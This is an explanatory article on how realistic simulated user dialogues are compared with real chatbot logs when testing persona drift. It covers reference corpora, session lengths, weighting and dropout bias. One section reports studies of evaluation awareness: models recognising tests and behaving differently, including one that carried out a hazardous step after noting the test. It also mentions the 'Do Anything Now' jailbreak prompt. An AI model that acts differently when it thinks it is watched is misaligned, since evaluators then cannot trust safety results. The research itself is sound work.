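# Realism of synthetic long dialogues compared with real deployment sessions

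## What a synthetic long dialogue is and what realism means

Developers train a chatbot built on a large language model to come across as a particular character, usually a helpful and even-tempered assistant. A company that builds a product on the model can add a role through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Persona drift is a change from the model's usual character or manner over the course of a conversation. Papers differ on what counts as usual. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term for a growing departure from an assigned role, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use it for slips out of the trained assistant character into harmful or bizarre behaviour.

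To find out how often this happens, researchers need long conversations, and they often have a second language model, called a user simulator, write the user's half. The model being tested is the target model, and the transcript the two produce is a synthetic dialogue. A deployment session is a conversation that a real person had with a released model for their own purposes. The test yields a drift estimate, which is the average amount of persona drift across a stated set of conversations. Whether an estimate from synthetic dialogues also holds for deployment sessions depends on how the two differ and which differences affect drift.

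### Why the tests run long, and why a model plays the user

A single-question test cannot show change over time. In 2024, Li and colleagues had copies of LLaMA-2-70B chat with each other and found significant drift within eight rounds, according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* gives attention decay as the suspected cause. Each new message adds to the text the model weighs when it composes a reply, so the system prompt at the top has less and less influence.

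Length may not fully explain drift, though. Lu and colleagues found that where a reply fell between assistant and non-assistant character depended mostly on the user's latest message. If so, long conversations produce drift chiefly because they have more time to reach strange content. A test's result would then depend heavily on what the simulator writes, whereas if length alone caused drift, fifteen turns of almost any conversation would be enough (a turn is one user message and the reply to it).

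Real people could supply the conversations, but this is expensive. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which crowd workers used chatbots for maths tutoring or for writing documents. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes each. Collecting them cost around $10,000, or $11 each, while simulated users cost less than 3% of that. Lu and colleagues ran roughly 3,600 conversations of up to 15 turns. With human participants at $11 per conversation, these would have cost about $40,000, without allowing for the extra length.

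Researchers could use logs of deployment sessions instead of synthetic dialogues, but logs contain people's private affairs and few researchers can get access to them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had access for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because they work at OpenAI. They used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, removed identifying details, excluded temporary and enterprise chats, and published only aggregate figures. Logs are also limited because the replies in them come from an older model, and the users were responding to those replies.

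Simulated users also make tests repeatable. A researcher can run one simulated user against ten target models and run it again next year. People differ a great deal, even when they do the same thing with the same model. Dou and colleagues studied 186 pairs of workers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, and 78.5% of the pairs gave the interaction different ratings. Simulation also allows tests that would be unethical with volunteers, such as putting someone in the middle of a breakdown in front of an untested model to see whether its manner stays steady.

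### How one dialogue comes about

Lu and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow a dialogue from start to finish.

1. They chose the scenarios: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI.
2. For each of these they wrote five user personas by hand. One is a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism and turns to a chatbot late at night, when the therapist isn't available. Another model, Kimi K2, then generated 20 topics per persona, each with a goal and a state of mind. In one of them the student wants to understand why minor feedback from an advisor feels paralysing. Five personas with 20 topics each make 100 dialogues per scenario.
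3. The scenario, persona and topic went into a fixed simulator prompt, together with rules of style: two sentences at most, one main idea per message, few pleasantries, no narration. The prompt also contains examples of bad and good messages.
4. The simulator wrote an opening message and the target model answered it. The target had no system prompt and saw nothing of the simulator's instructions. The simulator read the answer, wrote the next message, and so on.
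5. The dialogue stopped after 15 turns, or earlier if the simulator sent an agreed signal. The prompt permits that signal only as a last resort. When a thread runs out, the simulator has to bring up something related instead of saying goodbye.

A person then inspected the transcripts for naturalness.

Each of these choices fixes something that varies among real users. The list of personas determines how many users are in distress, and the cap and the rule against goodbyes largely determine the length. The prompt's opening line gives the purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior", so this simulator was not designed to represent the public neutrally. Other designs follow real dialogues more closely. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised the task in each of about 1,000 real dialogues and had simulators pursue the same tasks, so every synthetic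 dialogue has a real counterpart.

The simulator also has its own style, which the target model may pick up. Ko and Geiping paired different models in 20-turn debates and found that the partners moved towards each other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku shifted its partners' style a good deal, and GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily to its partners. A debate between two models differs from a user asking for help, but the result suggests that some apparent drift in a target model could come from the simulator. Lu and colleagues used three different simulators to guard against this.

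An automated auditor is a user simulator with a test goal. It may also invent the system prompt, the tools and the tool results. The main example is Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Its auditor works from a short written instruction, for example to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target model goes along with reckless plans. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model scores the finished transcript, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*.

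### Three senses of realism

People who call synthetic dialogues realistic can mean quite different things by it.

Distributional realism means that a set of dialogues has the same statistics as a set of deployment sessions, such as the spread of lengths, subjects, moods and typing errors. Liu and colleagues compare the two on eight such dimensions. The term applies only to sets of dialogues, not to a single transcript.

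Single-dialogue realism means that a judge, human or model, cannot tell a given synthetic dialogue from a real one. Dou and colleagues test for it by showing a judge model one of each and asking which had the real user. An accuracy of 50% is the ideal, since it equals guessing. (The realism win rate, how often the judge takes the synthetic transcript for the real one, expresses the same comparison from the other end.)

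Predictive realism means that the result of the test matches what happens in deployment. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, write the condition as

|M(CA, U) − M(CA, U\*)| ≤ ε

where M is some measure of how the conversational agent CA performs, U stands for real users, U\* for simulated ones, and ε is the error that the researcher will accept. An older and weaker condition required only that simulated users rank two agents in the right order. Bernard and Balog show with made-up numbers why that is too little. Say two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives 0.05 and 0.8, another gives 0.15 and 0.25. Both get the order right, but only the second is anywhere near the truth. For persona drift, a correct ranking would be enough to choose the steadier of two models. It would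 not tell a developer how many users are going to meet a model that has drifted.

A set of synthetic dialogues can easily have single-dialogue realism without distributional realism, or the reverse. If every user in a test of 100 synthetic dialogues has just lost a job and can't sleep, each dialogue could still be a real session, and a judge comparing it with a real session of the same kind couldn't tell which was synthetic. But if only three in a hundred deployment sessions look like this, and the rest are about recipes, broken code and cover letters, the set badly misrepresents deployment. Liu and colleagues object to judging dialogues one at a time because it can miss patterns across a set. Conversely, if the user messages from 100 real sessions were shuffled among them at random, the share of messages on each subject and the rate of typing errors would stay exactly right, but any reader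 could see that the transcripts were nonsense.

Predictive realism can hold without either. In Bernard and Balog's experiment, the dialogues were sequences of four action labels (query, request, feedback, answer), which no judge would take for a real chat. Yet for one of the five agents, the simulator that ranked last of four on both measures of behavioural similarity reproduced the agent's success rate exactly. The match looks like a ceiling effect, because both the simulated and the reference users seem to have succeeded every time under the formula that assigned the outcomes. The reason for the match would not carry over to a harder task.

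For someone who wants to estimate drift, predictive realism is nearly the only kind that matters. But checking it requires deployment data, often from after the release, when the estimate has already been used. Until then, the other two kinds of realism are the main reasons to expect a prediction to hold. If a simulator's dialogues look nothing like deployment, a single past match with deployment results is little reason to trust its predictions for the next model.

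### Evaluation awareness

Unrealistic dialogues are a bad sample of real sessions, and they can also change how the target model behaves if it recognizes that it is in a test. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness.

Current models are fairly good at this recognition. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, so guessing scores 0.5. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. However, the models were asked directly about finished transcripts. The benchmark does not test whether a target model considers the question unprompted in mid-conversation and acts on it.

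Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in use, so that the test overstates its safety. Results from the robot-control benchmark *SayDo* (2026) are consistent with this. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its visible reasoning contained a suspicion of being in a test, and in 39% of the others. That is a correlation, and in one episode the model noted that the environment was a simulated evaluation and carried out the hazardous step anyway. Experiments that intervene on the reasoning disagree. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or removing remarks about being tested, whereas Knecht and colleagues,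 working with open-weight models, saw small effects at most. A model can also recognise a test without writing so, which makes these remarks an incomplete guide.

Even the direction of the error is uncertain. A model may behave well because it is being watched or, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out, behave badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. None of these experiments measured persona drift. It seems equally plausible that a model which recognises a test would stay closer to its assistant character or that it would treat the exchange as a game and play along. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

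For a drift test, this means realism can fail in two ways that need different remedies. If the mix of dialogues is wrong but the target model responds to each as it would to a real user, every reply is still good evidence, and the researcher can correct the mix by giving some dialogues more weight than others. If the target recognises the test and behaves differently, reweighting won't help, because the replies themselves are unrepresentative. This problem is presumably worse in long dialogues, because fifteen messages in the same clipped rhythm are easier to recognise as synthetic than one.

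Some of the cues are avoidable. Anthropic, following Souly and colleagues, separates awareness that comes from the environment, such as implausible user behaviour or inconsistent tool results, from awareness that comes from the task itself. A simulated user who never makes a typing error is an environmental cue that a better simulator can fix. A user who presses the model for an hour about its inner life may also look like a tester, but removing that pressure would remove the test of whether the model drifts under it.

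To judge a drift test, a researcher first chooses a reference corpus, the set of deployment sessions to compare against, because distributional realism is always relative to such a set. The researcher then compares the synthetic dialogues with the corpus, starting with session length and changes of topic, which a script can count, then emotional content and role-play, then users' habits. Next, judges can try to tell individual synthetic transcripts from real ones. Once the faults are known, the researcher fixes those that better prompts and source material can fix, calculates how the rest affect the drift estimate, and checks the estimate against real sessions where they are available.

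## Choosing real sessions to compare against

Every set of deployment sessions comes from particular people using particular models through one site or app, and depends on how researchers obtained the conversations, so no set represents real users in general. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested how much this matters with seven collections of conversations. They hid the chatbots' replies, deleted giveaways such as privacy placeholders, and trained a classifier to identify which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For pairs of related collections, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy ranged from 63% (two releases of the same dataset) to 87% (two sets of conversations that users had shared).

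Differences in subject explain little of this. When Suh and Chang selected subsets from pairs of collections with the same mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up, numbers of turns and message lengths, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points. Since a classifier can tell one group of people's conversations from another's, its ability to tell synthetic dialogues from a real corpus doesn't by itself show that they are unrealistic.

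### Public logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers host AI models, in return for permission to publish users' chats. Users didn't need an account but had to consent twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). Before release, Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and similar details and replaced IP addresses with codes. About 22% of the data came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of the opening requests fell under "assisting or creative writing", and toxicity classifiers flagged a tenth of all user turns. Free and anonymous access presumably explains some of that.

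LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Vicuna demo page and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) acknowledges that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest systems. Duplicates were left in on purpose. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. This is a problem for a drift test, because a visitor who prods a model to see what it does behaves much like an automated auditor.

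LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first release of WildChat are also old, recording how people used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and other models of the time in 2023 and early 2024. Someone who had to correct GPT-3.5 three times might not have to correct a 2026 model at all, so simulated users who never complain could differ from the users in these corpora and still roughly match today's users.

There are newer logs like those from Chatbot Arena. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected conversations with models that search the web, and Suh and Chang include about 140,000 Arena conversations from 2025. Visitors to Search Arena saw two anonymous answers side by side and could vote for one, which differs from how people use chatbots at home.

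*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations without a special website or a consent screen. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for public links that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had created to their conversations, then downloaded the conversations and removed personal details. These users didn't know while chatting that researchers would read their messages, but they chose which conversations to publish, which biases the sample. A moderation tool flagged 2.9% of their messages, compared with 6% in WildChat. For persona drift, the bias could go either way. People probably keep conversations in which they broke down emotionally private, and may be especially keen to post those in which the chatbot became strange.

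### Paid participants, donors and company logs

One of the better public sources for current models is a paid study, *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a marketplace for study participants, and gave each of them two ten-minute slots to do a task of their choice with a chatbot. Participants also noted privately why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The sessions differ somewhat from deployment sessions because people picked a task at the study's request and kept stopping to write notes. The ten-minute limit also makes the corpus useless for judging how long people continue a conversation.

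Donated logs avoid that problem. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and share them. Their corpus, InVivoGPT, goes back to December 2022, long before the donors heard of the study. The donors are still a selected group, because they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify. Only 837 of the 2.6 million apparent users in the enlarged WildChat would meet those criteria. The researchers don't share the logs and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Other teams have collected histories from places that such studies often neglect. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), for example, draws on 1,252 donors in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

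Many people who could donate their chat histories don't. In the donation study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants finished and gave their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares users of the companion app Character.AI who donated with those who didn't. The 237 donors were more likely to be single and to confide in the chatbot, while people with higher well-being and those who used the chatbot most intensively were less likely to donate. Donors could black out sensitive passages first. A corpus like this may over-represent the emotional conversations in which drift seems most likely, though less than one that selects users for a bad outcome, such as the Stanford logs of people with delusions.

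Companies have the best records of real sessions, but outsiders see only aggregate figures. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), one an intern at Microsoft and the other an employee at the time, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled at random within each activity level. They published no figures covering 200 or fewer users, and gave many others only relative to a baseline. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI is also closed. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with WildChat is still very useful because it shows that, overall, WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its casual ones. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot ones, programming 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. However, Copilot is part of a search engine, and 62% of its conversations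 early in the study were simple look-ups, so it doesn't represent the public neutrally either.

| Record | Period | Models | Conversations | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 1.04 million | yes |
| WildChat-4.8M, public part | April 2023 to July 2025 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini | 3.2 million | yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 25 models | 1 million | yes |
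| Search Arena | March to May 2025 | 13 search models | 24,069 | yes |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | five products, 72% ChatGPT | 142,808 | yes |
| ThoughtTrace | 2026 | 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 2,155 | yes |
| InVivoGPT | December 2022 to January 2026 | ChatGPT | 138,231 | no |
| Bing Copilot sample | April to September 2024 | Bing Copilot | 812,650 | totals only |

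### Automated traffic in WildChat-4.8M

WildChat-4.8M, the enlarged release, is more recent than the first, but much of the added material looks like programs sending repeated requests to a free model rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, each a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations, which together account for 39% of the dataset. The most common, with about 200,000 copies, describes the model as "an AI named Zexy" in a group chat on Blockman Go, a gaming app. Others are instructions to label names in financial text, translate recipe ingredients into French, or decide whether a text is a job advertisement.

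The timing supports this. Nine of the ten most common templates arrive in intense bursts after September 2024. In the same period, the number of apparent users jumps and the share of conversations started by returning users drops. Removing the templates shrinks the spikes by more than half but doesn't eliminate them, so the 500-character rule probably misses a lot. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore dropped everything from September 2024 onwards in their main analysis. That is sensible, but it leaves the corpus much less recent.

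Treating the whole corpus as human introduces an error that is easy to calculate. Let H be the distribution of human conversations over some set of categories and T that of the templated ones, so that the corpus is 0.61H + 0.39T. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of category shares. A simulator that reproduced H exactly would still be at a distance of 0.39 × TVD(H, T) from the corpus. If the templated requests all fell into categories that people never use, that distance would be 0.39. Or suppose 10% of human conversations involve role-play and none of the templated ones do. The share in the corpus would be 6.1%, and a simulator with the correct 10% would appear to produce nearly two thirds too much role-play. A simulator that produced stiff, formulaic requests would look more realistic than it is.

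Summary statistics are probably distorted. The average user message is 296 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) in Zhao and colleagues' table for the first release, and 1,993 in Yan and colleagues' table for the larger one. The most likely reason is long pasted templates. Substantive findings can change too. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that the Blockman transcripts and another large group, made up of requests for Midjourney image prompts, shaped its results. Its main analysis leaves both out, which reduces the sample from about 27,000 conversations to 20,969.

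The same paper notes that both groups are real usage of a kind. A blunt filter could also remove human sessions, because people copy prompts too. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,337 uses, by 531 users, of "Do Anything Now", a text that circulated online and tells the model to play a character without rules. If enough copies begin identically, the 500-character rule would delete them as automated, although they come from people trying to push a model out of its usual character, and a drift estimate needs to include such sessions. It seems better to read the few hundred templates and judge each by its pattern of use. A text sent from many addresses over many months, with varied follow-up messages, probably comes from people, while thousands of copies within a week, with no follow-up, are probably automated.

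### Preparing a reference corpus

The researcher should first write down which deployment the drift estimate is meant to describe, since this decides which record is nearest.

For a general chat assistant, WildChat up to August 2024 and ShareChat make a reasonable pair. Yan and colleagues recommend using them together because their biases differ. WildChat's users knew that others would read their chats, while ShareChat's users chose which chats to share. Neither dataset is suitable for a companion app. Donated companion logs are a closer match, even if the researcher has to collect them. For a coding agent, the coding questions in WildChat are a poor substitute because those users pasted snippets into a chat window and the model couldn't open files or run anything. Closer matches would be donated coding sessions or SWE-Chat, a collection of software-engineering conversations that Jin and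 colleagues mention. A developer with logs of its own product should use those first.

After filtering out automated traffic, the researcher matches the real sessions to the synthetic ones by language and domain. Only 53% of the turns in the first WildChat release are in English, so an English-speaking simulator needs to be compared with an English subset. If the synthetic and real dialogues also cover the same tasks, any remaining difference is in how the simulated users behave. Otherwise, the comparison also measures whether the test has the right mix of tasks. A drift estimate depends on both user behavior and task mix, so it makes sense to report the comparison with and without domain matching.

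Earlier processing of a dataset can remove the behavior a comparison is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues built their reference set from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M but kept only dialogues in which the user spent four or more turns on a single coherent task. That suits their purpose, but the set can't be used to measure how often people change the subject. The 1.1 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) have the same limitation, because the researchers cut long histories into single-topic pieces and call each piece a conversation.

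Finally, the researcher sets aside a second sample of real sessions and doesn't use it while adjusting the simulator. If the simulator is a trained model, its training data matters too. UserLM, for instance, was trained on WildChat to write user messages, so a good match with WildChat may partly reflect memorization.

### Comparing real sessions with each other first

The second sample is also needed to interpret any distance at all. Two random samples from the same population never have exactly the same shares, so the distance between them is always above zero. With k equally common categories and n independent conversations in each sample, the total variation distance to expect from chance alone is about

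√((k − 1) / (πn)).

If two samples of 100 conversations are drawn from the same population and sorted into eight equally common categories, the expected total variation distance between them is about 0.15. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, it falls to 0.05. Unequal categories lower the distance somewhat, and finer ones raise it, to 0.30 for 30 categories and 100 conversations per sample. A distance of 0.15 between 100 synthetic and 100 real dialogues sorted into eight categories could therefore be due to sampling noise alone, rather than a flaw in the simulator.

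Measuring this noise is safer than relying on the formula. The researcher draws a sample the size of the synthetic set from the real corpus, compares it with the remaining real sessions, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The researcher then compares the synthetic set in the same way with real samples the same size as those remainders. Suh and Chang do something similar with random halves of one dataset and use the median distance as the noise floor. But half of the distances between real samples exceed that median, so the 95th percentile is a better threshold for deciding whether a simulator differs from real data at all.

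The split should be by user, not by conversation. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that WildChat users settle on their own phrasing within a handful of sessions and keep reusing it. If one person's chats are in both samples, the samples look too alike and the floor is too low. Similarly, the 100 synthetic dialogues per scenario in Lu and colleagues' design come from only five personas, so they carry less information than 100 independent ones.

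Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, show what the baseline adds. They had a model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared real with simulated users by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. For the baseline they matched each of 5,000 WildChat conversations per task with a held-out one in which a different user had a similar goal. Real users differed from other real users by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest of 24 simulators scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, roughly 9 and 20 times as much. Sampling noise can't account for gaps of that size. (The best score on writing belongs to UserLM, with its head start on WildChat; the next best was 0.466.)

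A baseline from within one corpus leaves out the differences between corpora, which can be large. Suh and Chang compared what users asked the model to do in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in ShareGPT, an older set of shared ChatGPT conversations, and found a total variation distance of 0.13, about ten times the noise floor. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found that when users replied to an answer they could check, they questioned or disputed it 30% of the time in ShareChat and 25% in WildChat. The two corpora differ in models, collection method and people, so we can't tell which of these produces the gap. A simulated user with a rate of 27% would fall between them. If a synthetic set is further from its reference corpus than chance allows, but no further than a second real corpus is, the simulator may have a fault or may resemble a different group of people. Telling these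 apart requires a closer look at who will use the deployed model.

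## Session length and changes of topic

Lu and colleagues stopped their conversations at 15 turns. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri's default limit is 30 turns, and a full run produces a dialogue of up to that length for each of more than 170 built-in instructions. Most people never talk to a chatbot for that long in one sitting, though a few go far beyond either limit.

### How long real conversations are

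In November 2026, Biswas and Lin reported the lengths of English conversations from WildChat and ShareChat, broken down by platform. They counted response pairs, each consisting of one chatbot answer and the user's next message. A conversation with three pairs has four user messages, so it normally has four turns.

| Platform | Mean pairs | Median pairs | Median in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.3 | 2 | 3 |
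| ChatGPT, shared | 7.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini, shared | 11.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok, shared | 6.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Perplexity, shared | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few very long conversations raise them. Gemini and ChatGPT have the same median, so the gap between their means must come from the longer conversations.

Even these medians are too high for sessions in general, because the table covers only people who replied at least once. A single exchange produces no pair, so it is not counted. Jin and colleagues found that single exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat and over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the median WildChat conversation is one turn long. Yan and colleagues give a mean of 4.62 turns for ShareChat as a whole, compared with 6.9 pairs (about eight turns) in the part that Biswas and Lin analysed.

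Conversation lengths in company logs look similar. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 Bing Copilot conversations per day over six months of 2024, which gave 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, or roughly 2.3 turns per conversation. But the number of user messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold over that period, mostly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. There was no such rise in WildChat. A length distribution from 2023 or 2024 may be a poor guide to sessions with a 2026 model.

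Older collections show the long tail of session lengths more clearly. According to *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), 27.7% of 87,957 shared ChatGPT conversations ended after one exchange and about two thirds within five, but some ran past 700 messages, probably because those users stayed in the same chat when they changed topic. In *PIPPA* (2023), a collection of role-play logs from Character.AI, the median conversation has 10 turns, the mean is 40 and the longest has 11,491. ContextEcho, a drift test, covers sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns.

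Researchers often remove the longest conversations while cleaning their data. The study of shared ChatGPT conversations discarded 8,412 of them, nearly a tenth, as statistical outliers. In the copy of ShareGPT that Suh and Chang used, long conversations were already split to fit a model's context window. Each of their Arena records covers a single vote and may be only part of a longer session. Anyone who takes a length distribution from a public dataset should check for such steps first, since the long conversations they remove or split are the ones in which a model has the most time to drift.

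A 15-turn dialogue is eleven turns longer than the median shared ChatGPT conversation but much shorter than the longest sessions. If drift grows with length, the last turns of the test will show more drift than most users ever see, but less than users with the longest sessions see.

### Which conversations to average over

When lengths are this uneven, a typical message comes from a conversation much longer than the typical one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) counted 391,562 messages in the 4,761 conversations of the Stanford logs, a mean of about 82 messages per conversation and a median of 14.

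Half of the conversations have 14 messages (seven turns) or fewer, so together they contain at most about 33,300 messages, or 8.5% of the total. The longer half contains at least 91% of the messages and averages at least 150 per conversation.

In general, if conversation lengths have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a randomly chosen message belongs to a conversation with an average length of

μ + σ²/μ.

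For PIPPA, where μ is 40.41 turns and σ is 145, this comes to about 561 turns. The median conversation there has 10.

A drift estimate can use either weighting. Let nᵢ be the number of replies that the target model gives in conversation i, let dᵢ be the share of those replies that show drift, and let N be the number of conversations. Then

conversation-weighted drift = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

message-weighted drift = Σ nᵢdᵢ / Σ nᵢ

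and the second minus the first equals the covariance of n and d divided by the mean of n. The two agree when drift has nothing to do with length. Suppose instead that a model drifts in 1% of its replies in the shorter half of the Stanford conversations and in 20% in the longer half. The conversation-weighted figure is 10.5%, and the message-weighted one is about 18%.

The gap can also go the other way. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), the longest stretch on a single topic was 42 exchanges in which a junior engineer set up a network switch and asked about each command. A conversation like that is unlikely to pull a model out of its assistant character. If most long sessions are like this, message weighting will lower the estimate.

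Weighting by conversation measures how often sessions go wrong, while weighting by message measures how much of the text people read comes from a drifted model. An estimate of how many users are affected has to average within each person first, because a few people can account for many conversations, as with the 19 users who produced all 4,761 Stanford conversations. For a general drift estimate, the conversation-weighted figure seems the better headline, provided that a separate figure for long sessions appears beside it. Otherwise, thousands of one-question visits would hide whatever happens in the long sessions.

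Synthetic tests tend to hide this choice. When every dialogue has 15 turns, n doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and the two averages are identical. They differ only when someone applies the result to real sessions, whose lengths vary.

Scores for whole transcripts, such as those from Petri's judge, also depend on length because longer conversations have more replies in which drift can appear. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of showing drift, at least one reply would show it in 4% of four-turn conversations, 14% of 15-turn ones and 26% of 30-turn ones, even though the model would be equally steady in all three cases. Comparing such scores with deployment therefore requires real transcripts of about the same length, or scores for each reply.

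### How conversations end

Transcripts don't record why real users stop. A user may have got a good enough answer or been interrupted. Some leave because the model is doing badly. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found WildChat users who gave up on a conversation and started a new one. Others come back later. Zhu and colleagues followed 2,032 long-term WildChat users, all active over at least 15 days, who opened 59,017 sessions, about 29 each. In such a log, a return after three days usually looks like a new conversation. Unless the product carries over memories of earlier chats, the model then starts afresh, without any drift from the previous session.

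Simulated users mostly stop when a program tells them to, as in the study by Lu and colleagues. Suh and Chang trained user models on real logs to write an end marker where the person had stopped, but they cut every dialogue off after four assistant replies, so these models couldn't produce a long session either. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) instructs its simulator to end the conversation if the particular user it is playing would naturally stop, and the test software records natural endings, turn-limit endings and errors separately.

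That record is worth keeping in any drift test. A dialogue that hits the cap has a censored length, meaning that the researcher knows only that it would have lasted at least that long. If 90% of the dialogues end at the cap, their mean length reflects the cap and can't be compared with the mean of a real corpus. The share of dialogues that reach turn 5, 10 or 15 is a safer comparison.

The way conversations end also affects drift curves. Lu and colleagues plotted the average position of the model's replies at each turn, using every conversation that had reached that turn and leaving out turns with fewer than ten conversations. If T is the turn at which a conversation ends and d(t) is the drift at turn t, a curve like this shows

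m(t) = E[d(t) | T ≥ t],

the expected drift among conversations that have lasted until t. From one turn to the next, the curve can move for two reasons:

m(t+1) − m(t) = E[d(t+1) − d(t) | T ≥ t+1] + (E[d(t) | T ≥ t+1] − E[d(t) | T ≥ t]).

The first term is real change within conversations. The bracketed term is the difference between the people who stayed and everyone who was present one turn earlier.

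That difference can make the average drift score rise even when the score stays constant within every conversation. If 50 coding conversations have a constant score of 0.1 and end after turn 5, while 50 philosophical ones have a constant score of 0.5 and continue to turn 15, the average is 0.3 up to turn 5 and jumps to 0.5 at turn 6. Departures can also hide drift. If the model has drifted in 40 of 100 conversations by turn 10 and everyone stays, the measured rate is 40%. If 30 of the 40 affected users have left in annoyance and all the others are still there, the rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%.

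The bias is probably modest in the study by Lu and colleagues. They plotted a separate curve for each subject area, which rules out the coding-and-philosophy problem, and they instructed their simulators to keep the conversation going. Some dialogues still ended early. They report 15,000 user messages per target model, which is an average of 12.5 turns out of a possible 15 if the messages came from all 1,200 conversations with that model. The last points on the curves are therefore based on fewer conversations than the first, and perhaps on more talkative personas.

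A researcher can handle this by printing the number of remaining conversations under each point and averaging the changes within conversations (the first term above). It also helps to plot the early turns of dialogues that later stopped beside those of dialogues that continued. If the two groups already differ at turn 3, the rest of the curve needs careful reading.

In a simulation, unlike in real logs, a researcher can have the simulator predict after each reply whether the user would leave, record the prediction, and continue the dialogue regardless. The same transcripts then give two curves, one for users who leave when they want to and one for users who never leave. The gap between the curves is the effect of leaving, though it is only as reliable as the simulator's predictions. Researchers can check the session lengths implied by these predictions against the reference corpus.

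### How often people change the subject

Estimates of topic switching vary about threefold, depending largely on what counts as a switch. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each user message in ThoughtTrace with the user's previous one. It labelled 12.5% of all user messages as completely new requests, meaning requests on an unrelated topic. Excluding opening messages, which can't be switches, the rate is about one in six. 76% of follow-ups extended or built on the existing task.

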